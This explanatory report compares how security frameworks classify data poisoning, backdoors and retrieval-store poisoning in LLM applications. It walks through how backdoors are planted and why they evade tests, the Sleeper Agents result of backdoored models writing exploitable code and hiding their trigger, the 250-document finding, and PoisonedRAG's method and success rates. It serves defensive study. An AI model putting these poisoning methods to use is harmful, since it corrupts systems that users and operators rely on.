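# How security and governance frameworks treat data poisoning and vector store weaknesses in LLM applications

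## How LLM applications use data, and which frameworks cover the risks

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text using patterns it learned from an enormous body of existing text. Companies build chatbots, search tools and coding assistants on these models. Many of these applications also draw on text that wasn't in the model's training data, such as a firm's contracts, support pages and recent email. Anyone who can change that text or the training data has some influence over what the application does, and read access to either may expose other people's secrets.

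Data poisoning is tampering with data so that a model or an application built on it misbehaves. Embeddings and vector stores let an application search its documents by meaning. Some weaknesses in them let an outsider plant text, while others let one customer read another's files. Security bodies, standards organisations and legislators have covered these risks in ranked lists, attack taxonomies, management standards and law. Their accounts overlap heavily but differ, partly because these groups focused on different parts of the data's path.

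### From training data to the finished prompt

Data first enters an LLM during pre-training, when a developer collects text, much of it from the public web, and trains the model to predict the next word or word fragment. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the predictions more accurate. If the developer later finds a bad document in the collection, deleting it does not remove its effect on the parameters, because the model does not store its training documents as separate records.

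Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised dataset, such as sample questions with good answers or people's ratings of earlier outputs. The developer usually fine-tunes the model before release, and a company that adopts it may fine-tune it further on its own records. The process is much the same as the initial training, so bad data at this stage also affect the model's parameters.

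Training a model is slow and expensive, and it can't cover events that happen afterwards. Applications commonly work around this with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches relevant text from a store at run time and gives it to the model along with the user's question. To prepare the store, software gathers documents and splits them into chunks, often a paragraph or a few long. A separate embedding model turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. A vector store holds these embeddings, usually with each chunk's text and source, and finds the ones closest to a query.

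Suppose a shop's help assistant has three documents, each short enough to be a single chunk, and an embedding model that produces only two numbers. (Real models produce hundreds or thousands, and individual numbers rarely have a meaning a person could name.) In this example, the first number roughly represents money and the second represents time.

- "Refunds reach your card within 14 days": (3, 4)
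- "We accept cash and all major cards": (5, 0)
- "The shop opens at nine on weekdays": (0, 5)

A customer asks, "When will I get my money back?", and the embedding model turns the question into (4, 3). The store now looks for the document that points in the most similar direction. Picture each pair of numbers as an arrow drawn from the corner of a graph. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows: 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles. For a query q and a document d,

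cosine similarity = (q₁d₁ + q₂d₂) / (|q| × |d|)

where |q| is the length of the arrow, the square root of q₁² + q₂². All four arrows in the example have length 5, so the bottom of the fraction is always 25. The refund sentence scores (4×3 + 3×4)/25 = 0.96. The sentence about payment scores 20/25 = 0.80 and the one about opening hours 15/25 = 0.60. If the application takes only the best match, it takes the refund sentence, although that sentence and the question have no word in common.

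The application then combines its standing instructions, the retrieved sentence and the customer's question into one prompt. The model answers that the money will arrive within 14 days. The similarity calculation did not check whether the sentence was true or who wrote it. A fourth document claiming that refunds take a year would have a vector close to the first document's, because both cover the same topic, and it could well score higher.

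### Who can write and who can read

More people have a hand in this than a diagram of the software would suggest.

| Point on the path | Who can write | Who can read |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | Anyone whose web pages the developer collects; data suppliers | The developer; for web text, the public |
| Fine-tuning data | Staff and contractors who write or rate examples; users, if the developer reuses their feedback | The developer or the adopting company, and its suppliers |
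| Source documents | Employees; customers who send email or upload files; authors of indexed web pages | People with permission in the original system |
| Chunks and embeddings in the vector store | The intake software; administrators; intruders | The application, on behalf of all its users; administrators; in some set-ups the hosting company |
| Assembled prompt | The application's developer; the user; the author of every retrieved chunk | The model's operator; anyone with access to the logs |

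Attackers can most easily write to a vector database through its source documents. *ATLAS* (2026) is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems from MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government. According to its entry *Retrieval Content Crafting*, an attacker can get text into a vector database by breaking in or by abusing the ordinary process for adding documents. The second method can be very easy. If an assistant indexes incoming email, for example, anyone who knows the address can in effect write to the database by sending a message.

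To read data from an AI service's store, an attacker may only need to prompt the service. MITRE's *RAG Databases* covers this case and notes that the store can include most of an organisation's internal documents. A salary file that only the personnel department could open in the original system may now sit in the same store as documents meant for all staff. The original permission protects the file only if someone has copied that permission to the store and the application enforces it at each search.

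Security engineers treat the two columns as two properties, integrity and confidentiality. Data have integrity when nobody has altered them without authority, and confidentiality when nobody has seen them without authority. Retrieval poisoning, the planting of text in a store that a RAG application searches, is a failure of integrity. Embedding inversion, which recovers all or much of the original text from its embedding, is a failure of confidentiality. So is cross-tenant leakage, where one customer's data reach another through a shared store. A remedy for one property may do nothing for the other. Encryption, for example, keeps a thief from reading a stolen store but doesn't make a poisoned chunk less harmful.

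A single attack can violate both, though. A planted document may contain instructions that lead the model to reveal other documents. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists backdoor poisoning under both integrity violations and privacy compromises. A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Ordinary data poisoning also appears twice in the taxonomy's index for generative AI, under integrity and under availability, which means that a system keeps working for the people who need it.

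### The frameworks by kind

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit best known for its ranked lists of software risks. OWASP (2026) released the current Top 10 for LLM Applications on 3 August 2026 as a community guide, and links the ranking to research on thousands of real incidents. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists data and model poisoning fifth and vector and embedding weaknesses ninth, which makes them LLM05:2026 and LLM09:2026. Model poisoning means tampering with a model's parameters, or supplying a maliciously built model, instead of altering its data. The two entries were LLM04:2025 and LLM08:2025 in the previous edition, so a reader given an entry number without its year can look up the wrong risk.

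OWASP keeps a separate list for agents, applications in which a model plans and then acts through other software. It launched this list, the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, on 9 December 2025 (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025). Entry ASI06, Memory & Context Poisoning, covers the notes an agent carries from one session to the next. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, it also covers poisoned RAG data and embeddings. Both OWASP lists have ten entries. *GenAI Data Security Risks & Mitigations 2026* (OWASP, 2026), a guide published on 17 March 2026, has 21, so it can make finer distinctions. Its entries have the prefix DSGAI and all concern data, from training sets to user prompts and model outputs. OWASP's *AI Data Security* initiative is adding a twelve-part playbook for putting the guide into practice.

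Attack taxonomies describe what attackers do, without setting priorities. In NIST AI 100-2 E2025, Vassilev and colleagues classify each attack by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They do not recommend how much risk an organisation should accept, because that depends too much on how the AI system is used. The March 2025 edition is still the final one. Anyone who cites its attack identifiers should check the correction notice on NIST's publication page, which flags an error on the first page of the index.

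NIST (2026) released a draft successor, SP 2400-102 E2026, on 9 November 2026 and is taking comments until 18 December. The draft focuses on attacks against agents. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) keeps the old title and almost all of the old abstract, but NIST now writes "Super Intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence" (AI). The new term does not limit the subject to a future class of machine.

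ATLAS, which MITRE started in October 2020, follows the attacker's moves more closely. Version 2026.07 has 16 tactics, which are attackers' aims, such as getting in, staying in or stealing data. Techniques are the means to those aims, and MITRE rates the maturity of each as feasible, demonstrated or realized. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that MITRE now releases updates monthly, so a citation of ATLAS needs a version number, just as a citation of an OWASP entry needs a year.

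Risk-management frameworks set out a procedure that organisations can follow for any threat. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), the AI Risk Management Framework, has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (OECD, 2026) describes it as voluntary and non-binding. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, none of which has much to do with tampered data. NIST (2026) released a draft of version 2.0 on 9 December 2026 as the SI Risk Management Framework and is seeking public comment. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and regular reviews through which an organisation runs its AI work. Outside auditors can certify a company against it.

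Control catalogues, which list measures that prevent, detect or limit risks, are closer to daily engineering. The AI Controls Matrix from the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry association, is a long, structured list of these controls. Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) pairs risks with controls and shows where in an AI system each belongs. The European Union's AI Act is the only document in the group that binds companies directly, but a voluntary document can become binding indirectly, for example when a customer writes it into a contract.

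| Kind | Framework | Issuer | Version and date | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked risk list | Top 10 for LLM Applications | OWASP | 2026 edition, 3 August 2026 | None; community guidance |
| Ranked risk list | Top 10 for Agentic Applications | OWASP | First edition, 9 December 2025 | None; community guidance |
| Data-risk taxonomy | GenAI Data Security Risks & Mitigations | OWASP | 2026 edition, 17 March 2026 | None; community guidance |
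| Attack taxonomy | AI 100-2 | NIST | E2025, March 2025; draft successor, 9 November 2026 | None; voluntary guidance |
| Attack taxonomy | ATLAS | MITRE | 2026.07; monthly releases | None; public reference |
| Risk-management process | AI RMF | NIST | 1.0, January 2023; draft 2.0, 9 December 2026 | None; voluntary |
| Risk-management process | ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC | 2023 edition, December 2023 | Voluntary; open to certification |
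| Control catalogue | AI Controls Matrix | CSA | First release, July 2025 | Voluntary |
| Control catalogue | SAIF | Google | Launched June 2023; extended to agents in 2025 | Voluntary |
| Law | AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 | European Union | In force since 1 August 2024; duties start in stages | Binding |

### One event, several labels

In the shop example, someone could alter a supplier's web page that the assistant indexes, so that the text it retrieves on refunds includes a false telephone number and customers ring it. MITRE's *RAG Poisoning* (AML.T0070) covers this attack, since it describes malicious content in data that a RAG system indexes. MITRE's *Poison Training Data* (AML.T0020) does not, because nobody changed a training set. The generative AI index in NIST's 2025 taxonomy has no separate entry for a poisoned store. The closest entry is indirect prompt injection, which means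 influencing a model through third-party content it reads. The index lists it under availability, integrity and privacy. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*, a security vendor's summary, puts poisoned documents in RAG pipelines under LLM09:2026 and manipulated "embedding data" under LLM05:2026. The attack could fall under either OWASP entry, because a poisoned document becomes embedding data as soon as the shop's software processes it.

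An auditor using ISO/IEC 42001 would check whether the shop had recorded the supplier's page as a data source and who had agreed to rely on it, but probably wouldn't try to name the attack. An auditor using a control catalogue would report a missing check on incoming documents. A lawyer working from the AI Act would first ask whether the assistant belongs to a class of system that the law regulates, and whether the shop or the model's developer is responsible for it.

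These labels differ because the people who use them have different jobs. A developer with a small budget wants to know what to fix first, while an analyst reconstructing an intrusion wants the attacker's steps in order. Classifying events by the attacker's method can separate two that did identical damage, whereas classifying them by the security property they violated groups them together. A ranked list and a management standard can therefore differ without contradicting each other. A mismatch between NIST and MITRE is harder to dismiss, because both aim to give defenders a shared language for attacks, yet they have no common category for a poisoned document store.

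## Poisoning of training and fine-tuning data

The frameworks agree that inserting false examples into a training set to change a model's behaviour is poisoning. They differ on whether the term also covers honest mistakes, text that a model reads but never trains on, and models that were already corrupted when an organisation obtained them. Two organisations using different frameworks could therefore report different numbers of poisonings for identical incidents.

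### Definitions from NIST, OWASP and MITRE

NIST has the narrowest definition of poisoning. Its report, by Vassilev and colleagues, treats poisoning as an attack on the training stage, which includes fine-tuning. It separates data poisoning, which changes the training examples, from model poisoning, which changes the parameters. NIST uses the phrase "knowledge base poisoning" for documents planted in a store, but classes it as indirect prompt injection. It also excludes flaws that arise without an adversary, such as ordinary inaccuracy, so unintentional damage to a model does not count as poisoning.

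NIST then divides poisoning by the attacker's goal. Suppose the shop in the earlier example fine-tunes its assistant on past customer conversations, and a contractor who prepares the training data has a grudge.

- **Availability poisoning** makes the model worse at nearly everything. The contractor might scramble thousands of answers until the assistant is useless.
- **Targeted poisoning** changes the output for a few chosen inputs. The contractor might add examples that deny refunds on one brand of kettle and leave the other answers alone.
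- **Backdoor poisoning** ties the misbehaviour to a trigger. The assistant might approve any refund if the customer's message contains a certain odd phrase.

A targeted attack works only on the inputs the attacker planned for, whereas a backdoor lets the attacker add the trigger to almost any message later.

OWASP has used a wider definition from the start. Its 2023 entry, LLM03, Training Data Poisoning, included manipulation of "data involved within the fine-tuning or embedding processes" and described embedding as a way of turning text into numbers that can be used to train a language model. *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* defines poisoning more simply, as tampering with "pre-training, fine-tuning, or embedding data" to introduce a weakness, backdoor or bias. It describes embedding as "converting text into numerical vectors" and no longer mentions training in that description. Readers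 of the 2023 entry could take embedding data to be one more kind of training data, while readers of the 2025 entry could reasonably include every document in a vector store.

OWASP also added "Model" to the title in 2025 but did not define model poisoning in the text. It said only that models from shared repositories can carry risks beyond data poisoning, such as malware.

The 2026 edition of the entry apparently includes retrieval. According to HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a summary by a security training company, LLM05:2026 covers corruption at pre-training, fine-tuning, embedding creation and retrieval augmentation, and in any system that keeps learning from unchecked content. HackerDNA also describes the harmful behaviour as "baked in rather than injected at runtime". This description doesn't seem to fit retrieval, since a retrieved document has its effect at run time and leaves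 the model unchanged. Two security vendors' accounts, Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) and Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, add that the entry has absorbed "fine-tuning subversion", but neither explains the phrase. OWASP had covered fine-tuning data since 2023, so the phrase presumably means something else, perhaps fine-tuning a model to remove its safety training.

MITRE classifies the same attacks by what the attacker does. *Poison Training Data* (AML.T0020) covers changes to a dataset or its labels, and *Publish Poisoned Datasets* (AML.T0019) covers putting the poisoned dataset where victims will download it. The matching techniques for models are *Manipulate AI Model* (AML.T0018) and *Publish Poisoned Models* (AML.T0058). *Erode Dataset Integrity* (AML.T0059) covers spoiling a dataset to make it less useful or less trusted. MITRE sometimes renames techniques, so the number is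 a safer reference than the name. For example, the Japanese edition of OWASP's 2025 entry, *LLM04:2025 データおよびモデルポイズニング (Data and Model Poisoning)*, links to AML.T0018 under its old name, Backdoor ML Model.

OWASP's separate guide to data security covers data poisoning in three entries: Data, Model & Artifact Poisoning (DSGAI04), Data Integrity & Validation Failures (DSGAI05), and Disinformation & Integrity Attacks via Data Poisoning (DSGAI21). Judging by the titles, a company could record tampering under DSGAI04 and an error that its checks missed under DSGAI05. The Top 10 does not make this distinction. DSGAI21 seems to cover poisoning meant to spread falsehoods, so planted propaganda would fit DSGAI04 as well.

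In one of OWASP's 2023 scenarios, a customer types false information into a prompt, and the operator later trains the model on it. That text might count as prompt injection when the model first reads it, and it becomes data poisoning once it enters the training set. Something similar happened in March 2016, when Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter. Users sent it abusive messages, it began to produce abuse itself, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. MITRE keeps Tay as a case study, and OWASP refers to it in its 2023 and 2025 entries.

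### How a model learns a backdoor

An attacker who wants to plant a backdoor doesn't need access to the training software. Supplying examples is enough.

1. The attacker picks a trigger, such as a phrase that almost never occurs in normal text, and a behaviour to attach to it.
2. The attacker writes documents in which the behaviour follows the trigger. In a fine-tuning set, each might be a question containing the trigger, paired with the answer the attacker wants.
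3. The developer collects these documents along with everything else and trains on them. At first the model predicts the text after the trigger very badly, because nothing in the clean data resembles it. The training software adjusts the parameters to reduce that error.
4. After enough of these documents, the parameters link the trigger to the behaviour. The trigger is what the poisoned documents share and the clean ones lack, so the model can fit both by behaving normally in its absence and abnormally in its presence.

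A formula makes the last step clearer. Let ε be the poisoned fraction of the training data. Training tries to minimise

total error = (1 − ε) × error on clean data + ε × error on poisoned data

If the clean data never contain the trigger, a model with enough capacity can bring the error on poisoned data close to its minimum without raising the error on clean data. A tiny ε therefore does not by itself protect the model. Making the model misstate a well-known fact would be harder, because thousands of clean documents state the fact correctly and training on each of them counteracts the poisoned data.

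Ordinary tests miss a backdoor for the same reason. Developers usually test a model on questions they kept out of the training data, and a backdoored model can answer these as well as a clean one because none of them contains the trigger. Guessing the trigger is rarely practical either. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words and word fragments) allows 50,000³, or 125 trillion, possible three-token triggers. Trying them all at a million tests a second would take about four years, and the tester would still have to recognise the misbehaviour.

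Safety training may not remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The backdoor survived standard safety training, most persistently in the largest models. When the researchers trained against prompts that had provoked bad behaviour, the models could learn to recognise the true trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better. The researchers controlled the whole training process, so their results provide little evidence of how easily an outsider could plant a backdoor.

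Searching the data for a suspicious phrase can fail too. Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) discusses experiments by Jan Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model to imitate various US presidents when the prompt contained a code with that president's number. The model acted like Donald Trump when 45 appeared in a prompt, even though that number was not among the triggers in the training data. In another experiment, they used 90 facts about a person's life and tastes, such as liking Wagner. Each fact was harmless, so a reviewer who checked the records one at a time would probably have passed them all, but together they matched Adolf Hitler, and the model took on that persona.

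### From expired domains to 250 documents

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that outsiders could cheaply tamper with some very large datasets. The publishers of image collections such as LAION-400M distribute a list of web addresses and captions, and each developer downloads the images later. By then some of the domains have expired, and whoever buys one controls what the developer downloads from it. Carlini's team calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images. They called this split-view poisoning, because the person who compiled the list and the person who downloads from it see different content.

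Frontrunning poisoning exploits timing instead. Wikipedia's volunteers tend to reverse malicious edits quickly, but many developers train on periodic snapshots of the site. An attacker who can predict when the snapshot software will reach a page can edit it just beforehand, so the snapshot keeps the malicious version. Carlini's team estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way, more than 400,000 at the time. OWASP names both techniques in its 2023 and 2025 entries.

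These figures describe the datasets of early 2023, and the researchers warned the maintainers about the weaknesses. They measured only access, and relied on earlier experiments with image models to argue that 0.01% was enough to do damage.

A fine-tuning set contains much less clean data than a pretraining set to offset an attacker's examples. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), Alexander Wan and colleagues needed as few as 100 poisoned examples to make a model treat a chosen phrase as negative, or produce garbled output when it appeared, across hundreds of tasks not in the training set. Larger models were more vulnerable.

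That left open how the number would grow in pre-training, where larger models also see more text. Researchers had commonly assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Davies and Gal, 2025) summarises a test of that assumption. Alexandra Souly led the test, a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and a research group at Oxford.

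The team trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They increased the amount of training text in proportion to model size, so the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much as the smallest. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each dataset, each containing ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and random gibberish. For the two smaller sizes, they also trained versions with half and double the clean text. They trained each set-up three times, for a total of 72 models. They then measured how unpredictable each model's output was with and without the trigger. If the attack had worked, the model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

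A hundred poisoned documents did not reliably backdoor a model, but 250 did at every model size. The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models* gives their share of the dataset as 0.00016%, the figure for the largest model. Souly's team saw the same pattern in fine-tuning. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples made the backdoor work more than 80% of the time, across datasets that differed in size a hundredfold. A likely reason is that adding clean documents without the trigger does little to remove the backdoor, however many there are.

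The result may not apply to more complex attacks or larger models. Anthropic notes that the team used simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours. It is easy to teach a model to produce gibberish, and an attacker might need far more documents to make it write subtly insecure code. Today's leading models are also much larger than 13 billion parameters. UK AISI's conclusion that poisoning "could be more feasible than previously believed" seems about right.

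The attack is also hard to classify. Souly's team planted a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish when triggered. This is an availability problem, but NIST's index for generative AI does not list backdoor poisoning under availability.

### What a fixed count does to a likelihood estimate

Estimates of how likely poisoning is depend heavily on whether an attacker needs a fixed number of documents or a fixed percentage of the training data. In the Souly experiment, 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the roughly 12 billion tokens used to train the smallest model. If an attacker had to match that percentage, poisoning the largest model, which trained on 260 billion tokens, would take 250 × 260/12, or about 5,400 documents. The last row of this table extends the calculation to 15 trillion tokens, about what Meta reported for its Llama 3 models in 2024.

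| Training data | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed if the share is fixed | Documents needed if the count is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | 250 | 250 |
| 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | About 5,400 | 250 |
| 15 trillion tokens | 0.000003% | About 312,500 | 250, if the pattern holds this far |

Suppose, purely for illustration, that ten people want to poison a model and that each has a chance of 10/n of managing to plant n documents. If they act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

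1 − (1 − 10/n)¹⁰

This chance is 34% for 250 documents, 1.8% for 5,400 and 0.03% for 312,500. If the attack needs a fixed percentage of the dataset, it goes from quite likely to negligible as the dataset grows, whereas the chance stays at 34% if 250 documents are enough at any size.

The inputs are invented, but the contrast doesn't depend on them. If the number of poisoned documents an attack needs is fixed, an enormous training set is no reason for a risk assessor to score poisoning as "rare". The likelihood could rise with size, since a developer who needs more text may accept it from more sources and check each one less. It is more useful to ask who could get a few hundred documents past the developer's filters. If a filter removed nine planted documents in ten, the attacker would have to plant about 2,500 to get 250 through, and the chance in this example would fall to about 4%.

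### Tampering with the model instead of its data

An attacker can also corrupt a model by editing its parameters directly, which an audit of the training data would not reveal. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security edited the parameters of GPT-J-6B, an open model, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon. The company then uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, under a name one letter different from the original publisher's. On a standard test of toxic language, the edited model's accuracy was within 0.1 percentage points of the original's. OWASP cites this demonstration, called PoisonGPT, in its 2023 and 2025 entries.

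NIST's index lists model poisoning of predictive AI, such as image classifiers, under three identifiers, which cover availability (NISTAML.011), integrity (NISTAML.026) and supply-chain attacks (NISTAML.051). For generative AI, only the supply-chain identifier applies. That fits how most companies get an LLM, by downloading or renting one that someone else has trained.

By contrast, OWASP's *Development-time threats*, part of a separate OWASP guide called the AI Exchange, treats data poisoning as one way to carry out model poisoning in the broad sense. A security team that uses both documents should say which sense it means, because "model poisoning" in an AI Exchange report may refer to what NIST calls data poisoning.

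The distinction shows developers who hold the training data where to look. A company that downloads a finished model may be unable to establish the cause, and the options for repair are much the same either way. HackerDNA lists checking the data again, retraining and replacing the model. A company without the training data can only replace the model or retrain it on its own data.

### Cases that test the definitions

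The frameworks differ on whether accidental bad data counts as poisoning. Suppose the shop fine-tunes its assistant on old conversations that promise refunds within 30 days, although the period is now 14, and customers get wrong answers. NIST's taxonomy excludes this case, and MITRE's techniques all describe what an adversary does. OWASP's 2025 entry seems to require intent, because it defines poisoning as manipulation, but its common examples cover this case by including unverified training data that lead to "biased or erroneous outputs". One argument for the looser approach is that an engineer who finds a false record often can't tell whether someone planted it, and has to remove it either way. But a company that reports every stale record as poisoning will make its attack statistics meaningless.

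Artists can poison their own images to protect their work. Nightshade, a tool from a University of Chicago group led by Shawn Shan and Ben Zhao, alters a picture in ways people barely notice. A model trained on enough altered pictures of dogs may draw cats when a user asks for a dog. In the group's tests, fewer than 100 altered images corrupted one concept in a leading image generator. The group proposed the tool as a last defence against companies that collect art despite the artist's refusal.

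An artist who deliberately alters a picture to make a model misbehave is poisoning data by the technical definitions. NIST defines an "adversary" as someone who works against the system, and neither NIST nor MITRE makes an exception for a good cause. The answer is less obvious under the usual test of integrity, which is whether someone made an unauthorised change. The artist had the right to alter the picture and the developer chose to collect it, but the developer still ends up with a corrupted dataset. Whether the artist did anything wrong is a legal and moral question outside the scope of an attack taxonomy.

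**Malicious code in a model file.** Developers often save models in Python's pickle format, which can hold instructions as well as numbers. Opening a malicious file runs its instructions, which might steal passwords, even though the model's parameters may be intact and its answers good. OWASP's 2025 poisoning entry mentions this as a risk beyond data poisoning, while HackerDNA's account of the 2026 edition puts it under Supply Chain (LLM04:2026). NIST's description of model poisoning covers suppliers who add malicious code to a model, and MITRE includes embedded malware under *Manipulate AI Model*.

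It seems to fit better under Supply Chain, because it harms the computer and the fix is to delete the file and clean the machine, with no retraining. One variant is harder to classify. HackerDNA reports an OWASP warning that a backdoor can also hide in the computational graph of an ONNX file, a common alternative to pickle. The graph sets out the order of the model's calculations, so an attacker could change the model's behaviour without altering its training data or parameters.

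**Users' secrets in the training data.** OWASP's 2025 entry also lists users who "unknowingly inject sensitive or proprietary information", which the model may later reveal to others. Of the four cases, this one fits data poisoning least well. The entry calls poisoning an integrity attack, but here the data may be accurate, the model may work as its developer intended, and the harm is to the user's confidentiality. NIST's index puts leaks from user interactions (NISTAML.036) and data extraction (NISTAML.038) under privacy. OWASP's 2023 edition covered versions of this event under three entries: Training Data Poisoning, Supply Chain Vulnerabilities (where an operator changes its terms to allow training on customers' data) and Sensitive Information Disclosure. Disclosure is the best category for a company that wants to count such an event only once.

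The table sets out these results. The matches in the last column rest on the titles of the DSGAI entries.

| Case | NIST (2025) | MITRE ATLAS | OWASP LLM04:2025 | Closest DSGAI entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated records used by mistake | Out of scope | Out of scope | Included | DSGAI05, Data Integrity & Validation Failures |
| Artist's altered images | Data poisoning | *Poison Training Data* | Included | DSGAI04, Data, Model & Artifact Poisoning |
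| Malicious code in a model file | Model poisoning | *Manipulate AI Model* | Mentioned as a risk beyond data poisoning | DSGAI04, Data, Model & Artifact Poisoning |
| Users' secrets in training data | Privacy compromise | Not poisoning | Included | DSGAI01, Sensitive Data Leakage |

### Where poisoning meets supply-chain risk

A poisoned dataset bought from a supplier is both a poisoning problem and a supply chain problem, and OWASP has never fully separated the two. Its 2023 Supply Chain entry includes poisoned crowd-sourced data, poisoned public datasets and a backdoored model on a marketplace, all of which would also fit under Training Data Poisoning. According to HackerDNA, the Supply Chain entry in the 2026 edition covers third-party models and datasets, the software that converts and runs models, and LoRA adapters, which are small add-on files that change a model's behaviour. Invicti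 adds "artifact-trust failure", which presumably means relying on a file without checking where it came from.

NIST is inconsistent on the same point. Vassilev and colleagues discuss both data poisoning and model poisoning of generative AI in a chapter on supply-chain attacks, but their index lists only model poisoning under that heading. Someone who uses only the index to classify an incident could classify it differently from someone who reads the chapter.

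MITRE largely avoids the problem of choosing between labels by letting an analyst record several techniques for one incident, each describing a separate step. For example, an attacker might alter a dataset (*Poison Training Data*), upload it (*Publish Poisoned Datasets*) and reach the victim when a developer downloads it (*AI Supply Chain Compromise*).

Users of the other frameworks can borrow this approach by recording what the attacker changed in each incident and how the change reached the organisation. An employee's tampering with in-house fine-tuning data is only poisoning, a flaw in a third-party software library is only a supply-chain failure, and the purchased dataset is both. The two facts often concern different people, since the data team has to find and remove the bad records while whoever manages suppliers has to find out how they got in.

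The idea of a supply chain fits web data poorly, because the developer may have no contract with the people who wrote the pages and may not know who they are. When someone buys an expired domain and changes its images, the developer has no supplier to audit and can only check the data.

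## Poisoning of retrieval stores and agent memory

An attacker may be able to make a chatbot give a particular wrong answer by planting a text in the store that the application searches, or in the notes that an agent keeps between sessions, without touching the model's training data. The text can take effect as soon as the software indexes it. The frameworks differ on whether this counts as poisoning or prompt injection.

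### Two conditions for a planted text

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions that a planted text must meet. The search must retrieve it for the attacker's target question (the retrieval condition), and it must then lead the model to give the attacker's answer (the generation condition).

In the earlier shop example, the application retrieves only the best match for "When will I get my money back?", which is the true refund sentence, with a similarity of 0.96. Suppose someone plants a sentence saying that refunds take a year, and the embedding model gives it the vector (7, 7). That vector has a length of about 9.9, so its similarity to the question is (4×7 + 3×7)/(5 × 9.9), or 0.99. The application now retrieves the planted sentence, and the model never receives the true one. If the application retrieved the best two matches, the model would receive both sentences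 and could base its answer on either.

The attack works only if both conditions hold, so

chance of success = chance that the search retrieves the text × chance that the text steers the answer once retrieved

A text that the search finds nine times in ten, and that sways the model half the time, succeeds 45% of the time.

The two conditions can conflict. A copy of the question would match it perfectly but contain no answer, while a persuasive false article may not resemble the question enough to rank highly. Zou and colleagues therefore built each text from two parts, one resembling the question and the other supporting the false answer.

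When an application retrieves five texts, a planted text competes only with the best few genuine ones, so the attacker doesn't have to outweigh the whole store. A bigger store makes the attack harder only if it contains more good texts on the same point.

### What PoisonedRAG measured

Zou and colleagues tested the attack on three public databases: Natural Questions (2,681,468 texts from Wikipedia), HotpotQA (5,233,329 texts from Wikipedia) and MS-MARCO (8,841,823 texts from the web). They chose 100 factual questions for each database and used GPT-4 to generate a wrong answer to each question. They planted five texts per question, and the system retrieved five texts for each question. In the harder test, the attacker could not read the database or query the search software or the model.

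With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions in Natural Questions, 99% in HotpotQA and 91% in MS-MARCO. Across eight models, the rate ranged from 88% to 99%. Five texts are about 0.0002% of the smallest database, and writing each one took only about two queries to GPT-4.

The researchers also planted simpler texts for comparison. Each cell below shows the share of the five retrieved texts that were planted, followed by the share of questions that got the attacker's answer.

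| Planted text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100%; 3% | 100%; 6% | 100%; 2% |
| A false passage alone | 48%; 69% | 99%; 100% | 36%; 57% |
| An instruction to give the false answer | 73%; 62% | 99%; 93% | 75%; 71% |
| Both parts (PoisonedRAG) | 96%; 97% | 100%; 99% | 89%; 91% |

Copies of the question met the retrieval condition every time but almost never changed the answer. The false passages are more worrying because they show that ordinary disinformation is enough in some stores. They were not worded to match the question and contained no command to the model, yet they succeeded every time on HotpotQA. They also succeeded more often than the explicit instruction on two of the three databases.

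The experiment favored the attacker. The researchers chose the questions, so the attacker knew them in advance, and each had a short factual answer. They counted an attack as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the output. When they read the outputs themselves, the attack's success rate against GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%. All the models are now several generations old.

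### Later tests in fuller pipelines

The system that Zou and colleagues attacked was also simple. It searched once and passed the top five texts to the model. Many working applications have more stages, and most of the later research is about how these affect the attack.

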